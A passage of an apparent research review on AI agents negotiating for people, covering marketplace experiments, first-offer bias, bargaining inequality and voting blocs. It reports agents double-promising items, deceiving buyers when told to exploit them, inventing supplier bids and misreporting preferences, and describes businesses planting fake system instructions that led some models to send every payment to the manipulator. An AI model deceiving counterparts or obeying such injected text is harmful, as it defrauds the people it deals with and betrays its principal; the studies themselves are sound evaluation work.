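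Under ordinary instructions, agents on all five models tried to promise the same item to several buyers. Sales targets and deadlines led to more attempts on every model. A buyer who receives such a promise believes it has a deal and may stop looking, while the seller gives the item to another buyer.

Buyers often failed to protect themselves. In 15.4 percent of the deals that the tested sellers made under ordinary instructions, both sides confirmed the sale as complete even though the seller didn't have the item or had overstated its condition. When the researchers told the agents to exploit other traders, the share rose to 33.4 percent, and to 55.5 percent for GPT-5.4. Average earnings for the week rose from $20 to $33 per tested agent, mostly from items the sellers had never held. Both the market's rules and the buyers' judgement contributed to these failures, because buyers could inspect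 goods at a meeting but not before confirming a shipment.

These results support the second premise as well as the third. Some agents trusted promises they shouldn't have, and others made promises that a careful partner would have been right to doubt.

### The first offer

Bansal and colleagues built *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market from Microsoft Research in which assistant agents shop for customers and other agents represent restaurants or building contractors. An assistant searches for businesses, asks about prices and services, and receives proposals. Its customer gains only if the purchase includes everything requested:

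$$\text{utility} = \text{value} \times \text{fit} - \text{price}$$

where fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise.

All the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received, choosing it 60 to 100 percent of the time. Even in the most balanced case, when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, it chose the first proposal 60 percent of the time and the third 13.3 percent. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose the first. The researchers estimate that responding first made a business 10 to 30 times as likely to be chosen as a slower one.

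A customer who takes the first offer loses nothing if all offers are equally good, but can overpay if they differ. If three sellers' prices are equally likely to fall anywhere between $8 and $12, the first offer averages $10 and the lowest of the three averages $9. The bias toward first offers also removes a protection that excluded players had in the discount game, where C could respond to a deal between A and B by offering A 0.6. If A signs as soon as B offers half, C's better offer arrives too late. C may then be left out because of A's bias rather than any weakness of its own.

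When these assistants' search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gains in one restaurant market fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned.

Newer models still stop early in some settings. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built nine simulated shopping sites where exactly one product was best for the user. Each site had a neutral version and one that steered buyers towards other products, for instance by displaying those products prominently or hiding part of the price. Across five model families, agents bought the best product in 78.6 percent of neutral runs and 17.3 percent of steered ones.

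Prominence alone caused part of this. When the researchers moved an inferior product into a sponsored position, the number of agents that looked at it rose from 45 of 60 to all 60, and the number that bought it rose from none to 48. In a catalogue of 2,112 products on 88 pages, GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning found the best product in 90 percent of neutral runs, but in all 50 steered runs it stopped on the first page and bought something worse.

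Bias towards the top of a list is less universal than bias towards the first offer to arrive. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) had 28 models choose between pairs of hotels and showed them each pair in both orders. Five small open-weight models chose the first hotel 88 to 100 percent of the time, while the other 23, including GPT-5.4, responded to the hotels themselves. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) found a much larger effect when two software tools had identical descriptions. Being listed first raised a tool's share by about 72 percentage points, though Claude preferred the second. Interchangeable agents are normally tied in this way, so a model that breaks ties by list position could leave out the same copy every time.

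Timing can also affect the terms of a deal. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that in simulated trading, the first offer pulled the opening offers on both sides towards it. Agents on the side that moved second had not yet made an offer, so they had no need to follow the first one.

Listening to more offers isn't enough to fix these problems. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) tested agents selling to several possible buyers. In one version, GPT-5.1 with high reasoning talked to an average of 3.8 buyers but sold to the one with the largest budget only 46.5 percent of the time. Without reasoning, it talked to an average of 1.1 buyers and sold to that buyer 69.1 percent of the time, partly because the buyer with the largest budget usually made the highest opening offer, so following that offer worked well. An agent that the researchers trained for the task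 talked to an average of 2.4 buyers and delayed agreement until the best buyer had raised its offer.

### False claims about oneself and others

Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses put false or manipulative text in their descriptions. Some invented awards or satisfied customers. Others inserted fake system instructions. The strongest version claimed that rival restaurants had closed after an E. coli outbreak and told agents not to contact them. An assistant that believes this excludes the rivals without hearing from them.

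Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by these tactics, and GPT-4.1 resisted most of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash had some trouble with the strongest fake instructions. Fake instructions often led GPT-4o and two smaller open-weight models to send every payment to the manipulator. Susceptibility to manipulation differed greatly between models, but all of them favored early proposals.

Even models that ignore crude tricks may undervalue honest partners. In *Advertising to Agents*, claims an agent could check had no more influence than empty praise, so an agent that describes its service accurately has no advantage over one that boasts.

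### When an agent cannot threaten

The fourth premise is that others can ignore an agent that never threatens, bluffs or retaliates. Instructions to be agreeable could have this effect, but they don't necessarily lead to exclusion. Take the random-proposer game in which any two players can share 0.9, all three can share 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. Each player can normally expect 0.3 and is in two thirds of the deals. Suppose everyone knows that C's instructions make it accept any offer of at least 0.05, but that it bargains normally when it proposes.

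In this game, an agreeable agent like C is hard to leave out but easy to exploit. A and B will both choose C as their partner because C accepts 0.05, while they would have to give each other about 0.3. C is then in every deal and A and B are each in half, but C's expected payoff falls to 0.23 and theirs rises to 0.33. Visible instructions would let C commit to accepting a small share, which it can't do in the ordinary version, and its principal would lose by it.

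Honesty, by contrast, can make an agent a more attractive partner. Suppose A can make a deal worth 1 with either B or C, each of which is equally likely to have an outside offer of 0.4 or none. B says truthfully whether it has an offer, while C always claims to have one. A can't tell when C is bluffing, so it does best to pay C 0.4 every time and keep 0.6. A pays B 0.4 only when B has an outside offer, so it keeps 0.8 on average.

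If C were the only possible partner, it would earn more by bluffing than by being honest. When B and C compete, A prefers B, and B can ask for 0.1 more than its outside offer while still leaving A with 0.7 on average. This advantage depends on A knowing that B is honest, which requires a track record or some way to check. B can still pressure A with true statements, such as "I have another offer and will take it if you go below 0.4." A rule against lying doesn't prevent such statements, though a general instruction to avoid conflict might.

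Models don't consistently avoid deception in any case. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested them under the Boston mechanism, a procedure for assigning people to places that fills first choices first. An applicant can gain by ranking a safe option above its true favourite, and the agents misreported their preferences extensively when doing so benefited them. Claude Opus 5 also invented supplier bids in the vending simulations. In both tests the agents pursued their own gain, so the results show what models can do more than how a polite corporate assistant would behave.

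Agents also differ in how they react to bad treatment. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, reasoning models mostly criticised players that refused to help, while ordinary chat models mostly made neutral comments. Some chat models also kept helping in games with a known end, when helping no longer benefited them. These results are the best direct evidence for the fourth premise, although the models were from 2025 or earlier.

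Chen found a firmer response when a group mistreated its own members. Agents running on 13 of 15 models then kept 8 or 9 of their 10 points instead of sharing them. Withholding hurts the others only if they need what the agent was giving, so it would do little to help the ninth copy in the database example.

Some agents also hold out for a better price. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, the larger Gemini agents accepted the other side's price when the two sides were still about $0.50 apart, while the larger GPT agents mostly waited until the gap had almost closed. The voters in Ali's final experiment rejected every offer that would have harmed their own group. The premise fails in cases like these, where a model understands the loss and the rules give it a veto. If two agents can make a deal without a third vote, the agent they leave out has no offer to refuse.

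The low opening offers in Godazgar and colleagues' experiment suggest that people may expect an AI to be weak even when it isn't. A firm agent would then have to reject several poor offers before people learned to make better ones.

### What better models could change

Some of the agent's disadvantages come from its position or the rules, and would remain if a perfect negotiator took its place. In the original discount game, that negotiator would still be left out a third of the time if each pair were equally likely. As one of nine interchangeable workers, it would still add nothing. It would also have no track record if the platform gave it a new name for every deal.

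A perfect negotiator would not buy from the first page of 88 or believe a fake warning about a rival. Some of these errors are already becoming less common. On *CAVEAT's* general shopping tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product in 51.7 percent of steered runs with little reasoning and 90 percent with a lot. On the large catalogue, where it had failed every time, Li and colleagues raised its success to 80 percent by making it write down the user's aims before browsing and check its choice before buying. The procedure's success depends on the model, though. Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open-weight model, reached only 4.2 percent with it on an easier set of tasks, and 22.9 percent after extra training.

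Improving an agent doesn't always help it avoid exclusion. For example, a slow seller with a good offer needs the buyers to become more patient. Better proposers could even exclude others more often. GPT-4.1 sometimes failed to pass a majority deal in Ali's experiments, but a proposer that predicted the votes correctly would always find a majority willing to accept little and leave out everyone else.

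Rules can remove some weaknesses without changing the models. A marketplace could reserve an item as soon as the seller accepts an offer, which would stop the double promises that Wang and colleagues observed. It could also hold all proposals until a deadline and deliver them together, so that none wins by arriving first. This approach has some support from research on matching procedures in which nobody can gain by lying about their preferences, so an agent instructed not to bluff loses nothing. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* found that under such procedures, model agents behaved as the designers intended even more consistently than people do.

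## What unequal agents mean for the people they serve

A principal bears the consequences of whatever its agent agrees to. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that bargain for users, lists what people entrust to an agent when they let it settle a medical bill or sell a bicycle: the authority to bind them, private information and a stake in the outcome. American law expects human agents to be loyal and diligent and to keep their principals' secrets. An AI agent can meet all these standards and still get poor terms because the agent on the other side bargains better.

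### Transfers and lost gains

Suppose a seller would sell a bicycle for $30 or more and a buyer would pay up to $50. A sale creates a gain of $20, and the price determines how they split it. A rival seller has an identical bicycle and the same minimum price.

| What happens | Seller | Buyer | Rival seller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agents bargain equally well, price $40 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
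| The seller's agent is weaker, price $34 | 4 | 16 | 0 | 20 |
| The seller's agent miscalculates, price $28 | −2 | 22 | 0 | 20 |
| The agents fail to agree | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The buyer goes to the rival, price $40 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

Only the failed negotiation reduces the total gains from trade. In the other bad outcomes, the seller is $6 to $12 worse off than in the first row, but somebody else gets that money, so looking only at the total would miss the seller's loss.

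### A market run by agents

The best evidence that a weaker agent costs people money comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which language models traded people's real belongings on their behalf. In December 2025, the company recruited 69 employees and gave each $100 to spend. Its model Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on the company's chat platform without consulting the people they represented.

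Anthropic ran four of these markets in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Participants didn't know how the markets differed or which one would count. The one that counted was an all-Opus market, with 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | p-value |
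|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 points | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |

The median price was $12, so each of the two price effects is about a fifth of a typical sale price. In one case, a broken folding bicycle went from the same seller to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did. Anthropic cautions that the estimated price effects could be too high if Opus agents also found better opportunities.

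The price differences are transfers, since whatever a seller loses the buyer gains. The extra deals are harder to classify, because an Opus agent might find trades that nobody would otherwise have made, or it might win trades that a Haiku agent would have made. If all of the extra deals had been new, an all-Opus market would have had about 36 more deals than a mixed one. Given the 782 deals across the four markets, each all-Opus market would then have had about 214, but the one that counted had 186. A single market is weak evidence, but it suggests that people with weaker agents would otherwise have made some of the extra deals.

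People with weaker agents didn't seem to notice the difference. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku averaged 4.06. Participants were slightly more satisfied with Opus's deals, but the difference was not statistically significant. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them. Statistical significance would have required 20 of the 28 to prefer Opus's results, so this comparison could have missed a moderate preference for Opus.

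The fairness ratings are easy to understand, because a seller who would have accepted $30 for a bicycle has no reason to object to $38 and usually can't know that another agent would have got $65. Anthropic's participants had more information than most customers would, because they saw their results from all four markets when they answered the survey.

The participants were volunteers from one company, trading cheap goods with colleagues, and both models came from one developer. Nobody had to hand over a possession on terms that Haiku had agreed to, because only Opus agents traded in the market whose deals were carried out. People might examine a deal more closely if it involved their rent or salary.

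### Stronger and weaker models

An earlier experiment pointed the same way, with models that are now long out of date. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models haggle over electronics, vehicles and real estate. The seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent had a budget. The researchers treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models as weak ones. They then compared 39 negotiations that ended in a sale whichever of these models took part:

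| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Average discount from the retail price |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 6.1% |
| Weak | Strong | 3.0% to 5.1% |
| Strong | Weak | 11.3% to 17.4% |

Weak buyers paid 1 to 2 percent more than strong ones, and weak sellers received 7 to 14 percent less. A seller's profit can fall by a much larger percentage than the price. If an item costs the seller $80 and would normally sell for $100, a 14 percent lower price cuts the profit from $20 to $6. The average sale was about $1.4 million, so the price differences above mostly reflect the most expensive items.

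The weaker models also broke their instructions. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in 11.8 percent of cases as a buyer and sold below cost in 7.9 percent as a seller. The figures for GPT-3.5 were 6.3 and 5.8 percent. Some buyers with a budget above the retail price paid more than retail, often after revealing their budget when the seller asked. Even apart from these cases, agents with larger budgets haggled less. The average discount differed by nearly nine percentage points between the highest and lowest budget settings. A user who tells an agent how much they can afford may therefore pay more.

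Some weak buyers also kept bargaining until the 30-round limit, especially when their budget was low. Zhu and colleagues had set some budgets below the seller's cost, so no price could satisfy both sides. In those cases, the agents wasted time but didn't miss a worthwhile deal.

Newer models make far fewer of these errors. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity of goods and a total payment, and only the buyer knew whether demand would be high or low. These are the results when each model negotiated with a copy of itself:

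| Models | Share of possible gains achieved | Deals that left one side with a loss | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best from each provider | 98.9% | 0.0% | 3.25 |
| Middle tier | 96.4% | 0.6% | 2.93 |
| Older models | 91.0% | 19.2% | 2.75 |

Moving from the older models to the middle tier matters much more than moving from the middle tier to the top. Of the three older models, only Gemini 2.5 Flash reasons before it answers, and it achieved 98.7 percent of the possible gains. Sarker and colleagues found a similar pattern among voters, who accepted far fewer losing agreements when they reasoned first. Liang and Xu recommend having software check that a deal is profitable before a weaker model can sign it.

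The stronger models achieved more partly because they bargained for longer. If each round of delay lowers a deal's value by as much as the instructions stated, the advantage disappears, and the best and the older models both end up with about 65 percent of the possible gains. In practice, a round takes seconds, so this matters only when delay really does make a deal worth less, for example because a person has to approve each offer.

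The split of the gains between buyer and seller depended more reliably on the model's provider than on its general ability. When a model bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer got on average 40 percent of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's Qwen models. When the best models from different providers met, Gemini 3 Pro got 67 percent as a buyer and 48 percent as a seller. Qwen3-Max got only 27 percent as a seller, although it wasted almost nothing when it bargained with itself. A company could therefore choose a highly capable model and still get poor terms when it sells.

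Among OpenAI's models, the stronger buyer got a larger share. Against the same seller, GPT-5.2 got 37.9 percent and GPT-5-mini got 35.2 percent. This agrees with Project Deal, where both models came from one developer. Liang and Xu didn't test Claude, so their study doesn't directly replicate Project Deal, but it casts doubt on the idea that the more capable agent gets better terms regardless of who developed it.

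### What principals tell their agents

Two people can use the same model and get different results because they give it different instructions. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra asked participants to write instructions for agents that would negotiate over a used Toyota. Without a deal, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal gave them $4,000 to divide. Participants wrote instructions for both roles, could rehearse as often as they liked, and earned a bonus based on their agents' gains.

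Everyone had the same goal, but the results varied at least as much as when people bargained in person. Differences in the text of the instructions accounted for about 63 percent of the variation in outcomes. The personal characteristics of the people who wrote the instructions accounted for about 17 percent, although the agents knew nothing about them. Better models made little difference. Bronevetsky (2026) reports in *Agentic Interactions*, a summary of a talk by Imas, that an even split was the most common result between people, and that the gender gap between agents ran in the opposite direction from the gap between people. The paper's abstract calls the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency" and suggests it could become a new source of inequality.

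In Project Deal, by contrast, the model mattered but instructions didn't seem to. Participants who asked for aggressive bargaining didn't sell significantly more items or pay significantly less. Their goods did sell for about $6 more, but they had also named higher asking prices in their interviews, and the difference was not significant once Anthropic adjusted for those prices. But an asking price is also an instruction. If these people asked for more because they were tougher bargainers, and not because they had better goods, the adjustment removed part of the effect Anthropic was trying to measure.

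The experiments also differed in how much the principals controlled. Participants in the car experiment wrote and rehearsed a full strategy, while Anthropic's employees gave a short interview, which the analysis classified as aggressive or not. A detailed strategy leaves fewer decisions to the model, so it makes sense that differences between models would matter less, although no experiment here varied the model and the level of detail in the instructions independently.

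People can also be wrong about which instructions help. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues held an international competition in which participants designed agents that took part in more than 180,000 negotiations. MIT Sloan reports that many participants expected a ruthless agent to do best, but that cold or ruthless agents tended to do worse.

The instruction with the largest effect in Liang and Xu's experiment was the discount factor, which set how much an agent should discount a later deal. Differences in it explained 90 percent of the variation in the split that the experiment's design produced. A principal can choose any discount factor, so an agent can bargain as if it had plenty of time even when its principal is in a hurry. In the experiment, however, each agent knew the other's discount factor. A real counterpart would see only a claim to be patient,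 which an impatient agent could make just as easily.

### From two parties to three

Nearly all of this evidence is about deals between two parties, where the other side must settle with the weak agent or get no deal. Adding a third party gives the other side an alternative, which can reverse a result from two-party bargaining.

Patience is an example. Suppose that C's discount factor is 0.9 and everyone else's is 0.7. If C and A bargain alone over 1, and each is equally likely to make the next offer, C expects 0.75. Now put C in the original discount game, where any two of three buyers can share 1. A proposer needs only one partner and will choose the cheaper one. In equilibrium, C must therefore be chosen just rarely enough that it costs the same as the others:

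$$0.9\,V_C = 0.7\,V_A, \quad V_A = V_B, \quad V_A + V_B + V_C = 1$$

This gives C 0.28 and A and B 0.36 each. C is in only 45 percent of the deals, while A and B are each in 77 percent. With the same setting, C got three quarters of the gains in a two-party deal, but here it gets less than an equal third because the others can avoid a partner that holds out for more.

An agent that concedes too easily may instead be included in every deal but paid very little, as the last section showed. An agent that is slow or unreliable is more likely to be left out. Suppose that all pairs split the discount evenly, but C's agent replies slowly, so A and B pair up half of the time instead of a third. C's expected payoff falls from 1/3 to 1/4, even though it still gets an equal share of each deal it joins. Comparing prices in completed deals would not reveal this loss. Godazgar and colleagues avoided this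 problem by also measuring how often players were left out.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest group experiment with models. In groups of three, players traded coloured chips that each of them valued differently. On each turn, one player proposed a swap and the other two accepted or refused. If both accepted, the trade went to one of them at random. The researchers ran the same games with 216 people, with language models from 2024, and with a program that estimated how much the other players valued their chips.

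That program, the Bayesian agent, picked the offer with the highest expected gain for itself. For example, it would choose an offer worth $2 with a 40 percent chance of acceptance over one worth $0.50 with a 90 percent chance, because the average gains are $0.80 and $0.45. The others refused many of its offers, but groups of these programs achieved 74 to 80 percent of the possible gains. In the version with three kinds of chip, groups of people achieved 59 percent and groups of GPT-4o agents 62 percent.

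People and GPT-4o reached similar totals in different ways. People tended to swap equal numbers of chips, while the language models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one. Some of the models' offers would have left them worse off. In a group of identical agents, the others receive what one gives away, so the total can still be high. Qian and colleagues warn that tougher opponents could exploit such generosity, but they never mixed different kinds of player in one group, so we don't know whether a generous agent would lose out there. The models are also old, and current ones may not be as generous.

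Exclusion can also shrink the total gain rather than just redistribute it, because two agents may earn less as a pair than all three would have earned together. Better agents would waste less through errors, but exclusion can cause this loss even when every agent bargains perfectly.

### People who have no negotiator now

The comparison so far has been between people with better and worse agents, but many people now have nobody to bargain for them. Seb Krier's 2025 essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* makes the optimistic case. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity. The essay starts from the economist Ronald Coase's idea that people could settle many conflicts privately if bargaining took little time and money. Finding the other party, negotiating and enforcing the result usually takes too much of both, so most people either accept the terms on offer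 or depend on the state to set a rule for everyone.

Krier imagines that everyone has an agent that knows their preferences and can negotiate for them at almost no cost. A family whose child has asthma could charge a diesel lorry for using their street, and the lorry's agent would pay or choose another route. Work that now costs $10,000 in legal fees might cost pennies.

The people with the least power would gain the most if organising were easier. If a factory wants to increase its emissions, one resident of a poor neighbourhood can do little about it. The agents of 10,000 residents could agree at once on a joint price and refuse to deal separately. In Murnighan and Roth's market for shoes, the weaker players tried to form this kind of alliance and mostly failed. Rasmusen and his co-authors also considered exclusive contracts less of a threat when buyers can communicate easily.

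Krier expects inequality between agents to be manageable. He points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's, and he thinks agents will become cheap in the same way. Until then, governments or charities could hand out vouchers for computing power or provide basic agents, much as public defenders represent people who can't afford a lawyer. Everyone, rich or poor, would have an equal vote on questions such as the character of a neighbourhood. He also thinks competition would drive out agents that serve their users badly.

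The argument is strongest where people now get nothing. Suppose a hospital has overcharged two patients by $500 each. A lawyer would cost more than that, so neither patient pursues the claim. With agents, one recovers $250 and the other, whose agent is weaker, recovers $150. Both are better off, despite the $100 gap between them. The evidence on newer models supports this part of the case, since even the older group in Liang and Xu's experiment reached agreement 97 percent of the time.

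The result is different if agents replace a fixed price. Suppose a shop that charges everyone $100 starts letting its agent haggle with each customer's agent. If customers with strong agents now pay $95 and those with weak agents pay $105, the second group has lost the protection of the fixed price. The phone comparison also has a limit, because your phone works just as well if your neighbour buys a better one, while the value of a negotiating agent depends on the agent it faces. A basic agent can therefore improve every year and still get poor terms.

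Krier's faith in competition depends on users being able to tell when an agent serves them badly, but Project Deal suggests that they often can't. Independent testers could help by running several agents through the same negotiation and publishing the terms each one got.

His solution for residents who hold out for an absurd price also has a gap. Each would privately enter the lowest payment they would accept, the software would combine these into one offer, and everyone would get the same payment if the developer agreed. The resident with the highest minimum could gain by exaggerating it, at the risk of losing the deal, though Krier argues that nobody would gain. Suppose three residents would accept 10, 20 and 30, and all must consent. The common payment has to be 30. If the third resident claims 35 and the developer can afford 105 in total, everyone gets 35. Krier does propose a tax on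 exaggerated claims, which would reduce the temptation.

Krier concedes that easier bargaining doesn't settle who starts with which rights. If a factory has a right to pollute, the residents must pay it to stop, but if they have a right to clean air, the factory must pay them for permission to pollute. A poor farmer may sell a right cheaply because they need the money urgently, however good their agent is. Krier would leave the starting rights to existing law and democratic politics, and enforcement to the courts.

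Others share this hope to different degrees. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, imagines agents as faithful representatives that negotiate cheaply on people's behalf. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity*, also expect agents to cut transaction costs dramatically, but they treat the net effect on welfare as an open empirical question. None of the experiments described here compares people who have an agent with similar people who have no representation, which is the comparison needed to test Krier's argument.

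*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) warns that people with more resources could use their agents to dominate others, a concern that *Agentic Inequality* (2025) develops into a framework. The 2026 paper also argues that agents could do much to reduce the power of online platforms over their users. The remedies it reviews include basic agents for everyone and credentials that let an agent deal only with others of similar ability.

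Such credentials would protect a weak agent from being outbargained, but they could also exclude it. If the best supplier uses a strong agent, a buyer with a weak one could no longer deal with that supplier. In the bicycle example, a seller who would have got $34 from a stronger agent would not have to sell at that price, but would get nothing without finding a buyer whose agent was equally weak.

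## Concentrated bargaining power and its limits

A principal with a weak agent can sometimes take its business elsewhere. That doesn't help if the same few parties have the advantage wherever it goes. Bargaining power can become concentrated in several ways, which call for different remedies:

- *A few principals own the strongest or most numerous agents.* A supermarket chain might run a thousand buying agents, while each farmer who supplies it has one.
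- *Many principals rely on one provider's model.* The companies on a committee may be rivals, but if most of them use the same model, their agents may vote alike.
- *A platform decides which agents may trade.* A marketplace can turn an agent away however well it bargains.

One company can hold more than one of these positions. Amazon blocks other companies' shopping agents from its store. According to Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, Amazon also has its own tool, Buy for Me, which shops on other brands' websites.

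### Access, quality and numbers

*Agentic Inequality* separates the advantages that agents give their principals into availability, quality and quantity. Availability covers whether a suitable agent exists and is legal where the principal lives, and whether the principal can afford it and knows how to use it. Quality covers reasoning, speed, reliability, disposition and the ability to use outside tools such as databases and payment systems. Quantity is the number of agents a principal can run at once.

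According to the paper, reasoning and tool use will probably matter most for inequality, but one can improve without the other. Cheaper models could give everyone an agent that reasons well, while a few companies still control the systems it needs to work with. If a store blocks shopping agents, for example, even an excellent one is of little use there.

Adding agents helps a principal most when it has few. Suppose again that sellers' prices are equally likely to fall anywhere between $8 and $12. A buyer who collects one quote pays $10 on average. With nine quotes, the lowest averages $8.40, a saving of $1.60. Another 90 quotes reduce the average to $8.04, saving only 36 cents more. Extra agents add nothing if they all ask the same sellers. *Agentic Inequality* cites similar findings from research on teams of agents, where near-identical agents soon repeat each other's work, while a varied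 group can outperform a single better model.

Having more agents also gives a principal more influence only where the rules make numbers count. A company with a thousand agents still has one vote on a committee that gives each principal one vote, but it could drown out everyone else in a public consultation that accepts comments from anyone.

People who can't easily do without their agents are more exposed to all of these differences. If an agent fails to dispute a hospital bill, a patient who can't afford to hire a lawyer instead may simply pay it.

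### A bloc of four among nine

Suppose nine principals have one vote each and a decision needs five votes. If their agents vote separately, each principal has a Shapley-Shubik index of 1/9, so any four together have 4/9. Now suppose four of the agents use the same model and always vote together. They count as one player with four votes, which leaves six players.

In a random order of joining, the bloc is equally likely to come in any of the six positions. It is pivotal unless it comes first, when it is one vote short, or last, when the five outsiders have already won without it. So

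$$\varphi_{\text{bloc}} = \frac{4}{6} = \frac{2}{3}, \qquad \varphi_{\text{outsider}} = \frac{1}{5}\left(1 - \frac{2}{3}\right) = \frac{1}{15}$$

The bloc's share of the power rises from 4/9 to 2/3 without a single extra vote, and each outsider's falls from 1/9 to 1/15.

Whether the four principals benefit depends on what determines the bloc's vote. Suppose every principal is equally likely to favour or oppose a motion, independently of the others. The bloc then wins on 31 of every 32 motions, because it loses only when all five outsiders vote against it. The next table shows how often the result matches what a principal wants.

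| How the four agents vote | For a principal in the bloc | For an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Separately, each for its own principal | 64% | 64% |
| Together, with the majority of their principals (ties broken by chance) | 68% | 53% |
| Together, by a default unrelated to their principals' wishes | 50% | 53% |

When the bloc follows the majority of its principals, the principals gain a little and the outsiders lose a lot. When it follows a default that came with the model, its principals do no better than a coin toss and slightly worse than the outsiders. The bloc still has an index of 2/3, but the power belongs to whoever set the default, or possibly to nobody if the default is an accident of training.

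### Would copies vote together?

Agents can form such a bloc without being loyal to each other, because copies of a model that read the same proposal without clear instructions may reach the same conclusion. Clear instructions can separate them, as happened in Ali's experiments when copies of one model represented rival groups. Del Giudice and colleagues likewise found no factions among unlabelled copies, and Murphy found only a small preference for agents from the same provider.

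The four-vote bloc is therefore an extreme case. Suppose the agents follow their own principals on nine motions out of ten and a shared default on the tenth. Averaged over the ten motions, their combined index is about 0.47, only slightly above the 0.44 they would have if they always voted separately. The risk is greatest on questions the principals never thought to give instructions about, some of which may be important.

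The claim that a bloc would serve its provider needs separate support. A provider can change every copy at once through an update, which no ordinary voting alliance can do. It may also have a financial interest in what its agents choose. Meta, for instance, expects a small commission on purchases made through Muse, its personal agent, according to UA.News' *Amazon and Meta discuss Muse AI agent's access to online store*. A commission gives a provider a reason to steer users towards shops that pay it, but doesn't show that the provider does so.

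Agents also learn a lot about their users, who may not know where that information goes. IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* describes a complaint filed on 27 November 2026 against Perplexity, the AI company that makes the Comet web browser. Two users allege that Comet kept sending the company the addresses of pages they visited after they switched off access to their browsing history. No court has ruled on the claim. A provider that held such information about the principals on both sides of a negotiation would know more about each side's limits than the other side did.

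### Does advantage compound?

A common worry is that a principal with better agents gets better deals, spends the profits on still better agents, and moves further ahead each year. The argument depends on two quantities. Let $g_t$ be how much more the leader spends on agents than its rival in year $t$. Suppose each extra dollar earns the leader $r$ dollars more from its deals, and it spends a share $s$ of those earnings on next year's agents. Then

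$$g_{t+1} = r\,s\,g_t$$

The gap grows only if $rs$ is greater than 1. If each extra dollar brings in $3 and the leader reinvests half, the gap grows by half every year. If each extra dollar brings in $1.50 and the leader still reinvests half, the gap shrinks by a quarter every year.

The return is also likely to fall as spending rises, as it did with the extra price quotes. Suppose an extra $g$ dollars of spending brings in $10\sqrt{g}$ dollars, and the leader again reinvests half. A gap of $1 then grows to $5, $11 and $17 over the next three years, but never passes $25.

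Advantage compounds only if better agents get better terms even at high levels of ability, and if money can buy something that rivals can't get. Project Deal and Liang and Xu's negotiations gave mixed evidence on the first condition. As for the second, if everyone can rent the best model for a few dollars, a rich company can't get a better model than its rivals by spending more.

*Agentic Inequality* describes a loop in which a large firm uses its private data to improve its agents, the better service attracts more users, and those users generate more data. This argument is stronger than the one about reinvested profits, because a rival can't rent the data. The paper also describes a counterweight: the falling price of running models could let small firms do work that used to require a large staff. It predicts that most people will have a basic agent, but that the most valuable uses will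 remain unequally distributed.

Entry is easier for firms that use agents than for firms that build them, because a new shop can rent a model but few companies can afford to train a leading one. Cheap models may therefore reduce inequality between principals while still leaving many of them dependent on one provider.

No experiment on bargaining agents has let a principal spend its winnings on a better agent, so no one has measured $r$ or $s$. An advantage could plausibly compound through private data or privileged access, but it seems less likely to compound through the model alone as long as several providers sell good models to anyone.

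### Organising against a bloc

Weaker principals can also combine against a strong one. In the committee of nine, the five outsiders together have enough votes to win, but each has a reason to leave the organising to the others. The next table shows the indices if some of them form a bloc of their own and share its power equally.

| Outsiders in the counter-bloc | Original bloc of four | Each member of the counter-bloc | Each remaining outsider |
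|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | – | 0.07 |
| Two | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Three | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Four | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| All five | 0.00 | 0.20 | – |

If all five unite, each has three times as much power as before. But at each step toward that, the next outsider would have more power by staying out than by joining. The first two to unite even lose power, because they are pivotal less often together than separately. Once the other four have united, the remaining outsider has as much power as either bloc.

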